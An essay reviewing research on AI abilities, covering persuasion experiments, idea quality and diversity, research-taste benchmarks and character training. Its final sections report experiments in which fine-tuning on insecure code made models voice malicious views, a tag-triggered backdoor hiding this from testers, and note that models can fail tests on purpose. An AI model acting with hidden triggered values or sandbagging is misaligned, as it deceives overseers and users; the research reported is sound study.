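Epoch AI considers Claude's pattern of strengths weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It is more persuaded by the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material. Developers would have less reason to buy practice tasks for each industry if general ability carried over by itself. But they might still buy such tasks in a deep world, if the underlying ability grows through practice in many fields.

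In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra became more intelligent but less useful in many ways, which suggests that abilities can also change in opposite directions. This is the impression of one user, though an experienced one.

Existing models also don't include the most revealing case, a very capable reasoner that developers never trained to act. Such a model would show whether agency appears by itself, but companies have little reason to build one. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would come close. Highly intelligent models with little agency may therefore be missing only because nobody wants to sell them.

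Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that their developers did not train for, and checking whether the results correlate with general capability. Outsiders can't easily do this, because companies rarely disclose what data they trained their models on. The answer matters for qualities that no developer knows how to train. Practical wisdom, for example, might improve as a by-product of better reasoning in a deep world, but in a contingent world it would improve only if someone worked out how to teach it and was willing to pay for the training.

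## Experiments on AI persuasion, creativity, judgement and values

In post-training, developers shape a model's behaviour, usually by showing it examples of good answers and then rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a computer confirms are correct. Researchers can give copies of one model different kinds of post-training, or give models of different sizes the same post-training, and see what changes. They can't do the equivalent with people, because they can't raise the same child in several different ways.

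### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The table shows how much several changes to the models increased their effect on ratings, and what happened to the share of their factual claims that were accurate.

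| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, same post-training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on conversations that had worked | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
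| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the strongest models |

Among models with identical post-training, those trained with more computing power were more persuasive, which is good evidence that persuasiveness grows with general ability. But the effect was small: the two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably the same size, differed in persuasiveness by about twice as much. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

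A second model predicted how far each draft reply would move the participant, and the participant saw only the draft with the highest prediction. This selection involved no further training of the model writing the drafts, yet it let a small Llama model move people by about 9 points instead of 6, which matched the older GPT-4o. The Llama model could already write more persuasive replies but usually didn't send them, so part of its apparent lack of ability was really a tendency to say less persuasive things.

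In these conversations, facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did, and understanding the listener contributed little. Models told to rely on evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from research on persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

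This also made the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o relied on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent information made more false claims without changing more minds. Perhaps accuracy fell because the models had to supply dozens of facts and ran out of true ones.

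### AI against human persuaders

Early studies comparing AI and human persuaders had mixed results on which was more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context. The human persuaders in many of the early studies also had little reason to try.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a chat partner argued for one of two options, sometimes the wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. Quiz takers chose the option Claude argued for 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the human persuaders.

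People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders raised it to 78% and lowered it to 62%. So Claude's skill helped or harmed people depending on what the researchers told it to do.

Claude's lead also shrank by roughly one point per question, from about 13 points on the first. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude followed its later advice 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. They showed no such loss of trust in human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. If power depends mostly on authority and trust, as Patel argues, winning one exchange matters less than it seems, because a persuader who misleads people may lose their trust.

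The human persuaders in that trial were ordinary members of an online panel. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, while the AI models moved them by about 13. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

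Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it reply as slowly and briefly as a person. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. So with short messages the models were as persuasive as world-class debaters, and their advantage came from speed. Whether speed counts as intelligence depends on the definition. It does if intelligence means achieving goals, because speed helps win arguments.

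Despite a median of about 10,000 career conversations, professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, about the same as members of the public who had won through an online persuasion tournament (7.2). Their skills may not carry over fully to typing, but they also did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 at fundraising, their own line of work. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p and talking to Claude raised it by 21p.

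Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### One good idea and many different ones

A new research idea may take months to test, whereas a persuader finds out within minutes whether an argument worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore had researchers carry out ideas about language technology, some from human experts and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned 43 ideas to the researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. Other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

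| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the work | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall, before | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Overall, after | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher as proposals, but the AI ideas lost that lead once the projects were carried out. With so few projects, the final human advantage could be chance, but the larger drop in ratings for AI ideas almost certainly wasn't. Reviewers who see only a proposal can reward it for sounding promising. The human experts may have dropped ideas they knew would be awkward to carry out, a kind of practical judgement that reviewers can't easily see in a proposal.

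Newer models show a similar weakness. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four fields up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers published in 2026. Blind reviewers rated a sample of both. The proposals scored slightly lower than the papers on presentation (58 against 63 out of 100) and much lower on expected success (50 against 71).

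This comparison favours the people, because published papers mostly describe ideas that researchers had already got to work, and none of the six models was among the strongest available. Zhong and colleagues also scored models by how often their ideas matched those in the papers, and the AI populations reached only 18% of the level at which the papers matched one another. But matching what people went on to do is evidently not the same as having good ideas, because the model that matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, got the worst ratings from reviewers.

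All these scores rate single ideas, but a group also needs ideas that differ from one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used a program to rate how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar. Asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

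Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. When they asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt alone produced more variety.

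Neither study asked people for metaphors, and many people would also think of a river. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 102 people with 22 models on the alternate uses task and two other tests of divergent thinking. Individually, the models were at least as original as the people, but their answers were much more alike than the people's were, even when the comparison included only one model from each company.

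Ordinary creativity tests can't detect this problem because they score one person at a time. Suppose a firm asks 100 people for a slogan and gets 60 different ones, then asks 100 copies of a model and gets five. Even if the average AI slogan is better, the firm may do better with the people because it can choose the best of 60. If Henrich is right that diverse groups innovate faster, a large population of similar models would be less inventive than its members' scores suggest.

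Intelligence doesn't seem to make the models alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed one model, Olmo 3, through each stage of post-training. An AI judge preferred the fully trained versions' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories were about 63% less varied. Versions trained only on rewards, without example answers, kept nearly all their variety, but their stories were no better than the original model's.

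The training examples made a large difference. Training on answers from only two other models removed 62% of the variety in a model's answers across 15 tasks. Retraining on answers from more sources typically restored about 40% of what was lost. On problems with a right answer, some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so losing it did no harm.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse at tasks that call for unpredictability. For example, post-trained models asked for a random number tend to output 7. Given the Olmo results, the correlation more likely arises because post-training both raises benchmark scores and reduces variety than because greater intelligence makes models less original.

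### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists use the phrase "research taste" for good judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two of these in AI models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate AI coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the report and decides what to do next. Because every model uses the same coding agent, its own programming skill makes little difference.

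The test has eight AI research problems, such as choosing what data to train a model on, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, made attempts under the same conditions. Models are scored against the best expert attempt on each problem. A model that matches the expert's result in 20 hours, when the expert needed 40, scores 2.

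Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models for this skill directly. If so, much of what people call scientific judgement has improved as a by-product of general ability. One model also tended to score higher when it was given longer to think, which suggests that reasoning contributes to this kind of judgement.

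The models still made some poor judgements. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. No model came up with a wholly new technique in the 540 solutions that the researchers classified. By the same classification, neither did the experts, so 40 hours on one chip may leave little room for invention.

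The problems also provide unusually good feedback, since every attempt gets a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the score on four of them and told the model only roughly what they wanted, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so their results might have fallen too. But the intelligence-plus-time argument would lead us to expect a drop, because it relies on feedback. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem is worth solving, the part of research taste closest to practical wisdom.

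### Emotional understanding and wisdom

In 2025, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. One of these, by MacCann and Roberts, includes questions about relief and regret. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. They may have seen some of the questions in training. But GPT-4 also wrote new questions for each test that people found about as hard as the originals, which is difficult to explain by memorization alone.

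These results are consistent with evidence from people that understanding emotions is partly a form of intelligence. We can't infer anything about kindness from either these results or the human evidence.

Wisdom is harder to test. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues describe it as what people use on problems too ambiguous, new or uncertain to solve by calculation. They focus mostly on metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. They think AI systems are weak at this, and the habit of not repeating experiments is a good example of what they mean.

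People score higher on wisdom tests when they admit uncertainty and mention other perspectives. A model can learn to do both in every answer, even when it ought to be certain. One way to detect this is to compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Of 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70 should be correct. This check works for questions with known answers, which excludes advice on matters such as whether to leave a marriage.

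When a question has no known answer, researchers usually score answers by their agreement with experts. Anthropic did this in TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time when it thought hard and 48% when it didn't. Random guessing would average 50%, but could reach 60% by luck with only 92 pairs.

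This result is much weaker than TasteVal's, though Fable 5 is an older model than Opus 5.5. Another difference that probably matters is that a model in TasteVal can try something and see what happens, while in TASTE it has to judge in advance. A test of agreement with experts also can't measure judgement better than theirs, because a wiser model would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

### Training that changes values

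In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious. It recommended dangerous activities and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

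This effect seems to depend on the apparent motive behind the insecure code, not only on its flaws. When the user in the examples asked for the same code for a security class, it had almost no effect on the model's other answers. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and training on deceitful code pushes it towards the malicious ones.

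The experiment suggests that a model's values can change a great deal without any gain in understanding, and that they change together. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a mind that cheats at programming and is otherwise kind, but this kind of training didn't produce one.

The result would mean less if the training had damaged the model, since a damaged model might give alarming answers by accident. Betley and colleagues left out answers that made no sense. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later trained models on other kinds of harmful advice, and some gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. But coherence doesn't show that a model kept its other abilities, because it could become worse at mathematics and still write clear sentences.

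Work on giving models a good character is a better check on whether character follows from intelligence. In 2024 Anthropic described how it trained Claude to be curious and open-minded. The model writes messages that are relevant to a trait, drafts several replies to each and ranks the replies by how well they express the trait. The developers then train the model on these rankings. This only works if the model already understands the trait, so its intelligence helps the developers give it a character that it did not develop on its own.

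Sharan Maiya and colleagues published an open version of this method in 2025, in *Open Character Training*. They gave three freely available models 11 different characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, and found little or no effect on scores in ordinary ability tests. Studies of kindness and IQ in people can only look for a correlation, but here the researchers could make the same model act caring or malevolent while holding its ability roughly constant. These models were far less capable than today's best, so a much more intelligent one might still resist such training, though nobody has shown that it would.

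### Displaying a trait and having it

For persuasion, the difference between displaying a trait and having it hardly matters, because a model that changes people's minds has persuaded them, whatever went on inside it. The same is true of producing a sound experiment or an original proof. A model can fail a test on purpose to hide an ability, but it can't pass without the ability if the test is new to it and measures the right thing.

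A model can appear kind and honest without being so. In another version of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the request. The model often gave malicious answers to other questions when the tag was present, but did so less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. Anyone who tested the model without knowing about the tag would have concluded that its values were good.

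People can also behave well only while someone is watching, but few keep it up for years, and those who know them usually notice. A model may have no such history, and it may meet a situation for the first time after millions of people have started using it. Evidence of a disposition therefore has to come from many different situations, including some in which behaving well requires giving something up and nothing suggests that the model is being tested. Maiya and colleagues made a start on this by trying to talk their models out of character. Trained characters held up better than those merely described in an instruction. In that respect a trained character is more like a habit than an actor's part, though a system that cares about nobody could still have a habit of writing caring replies.
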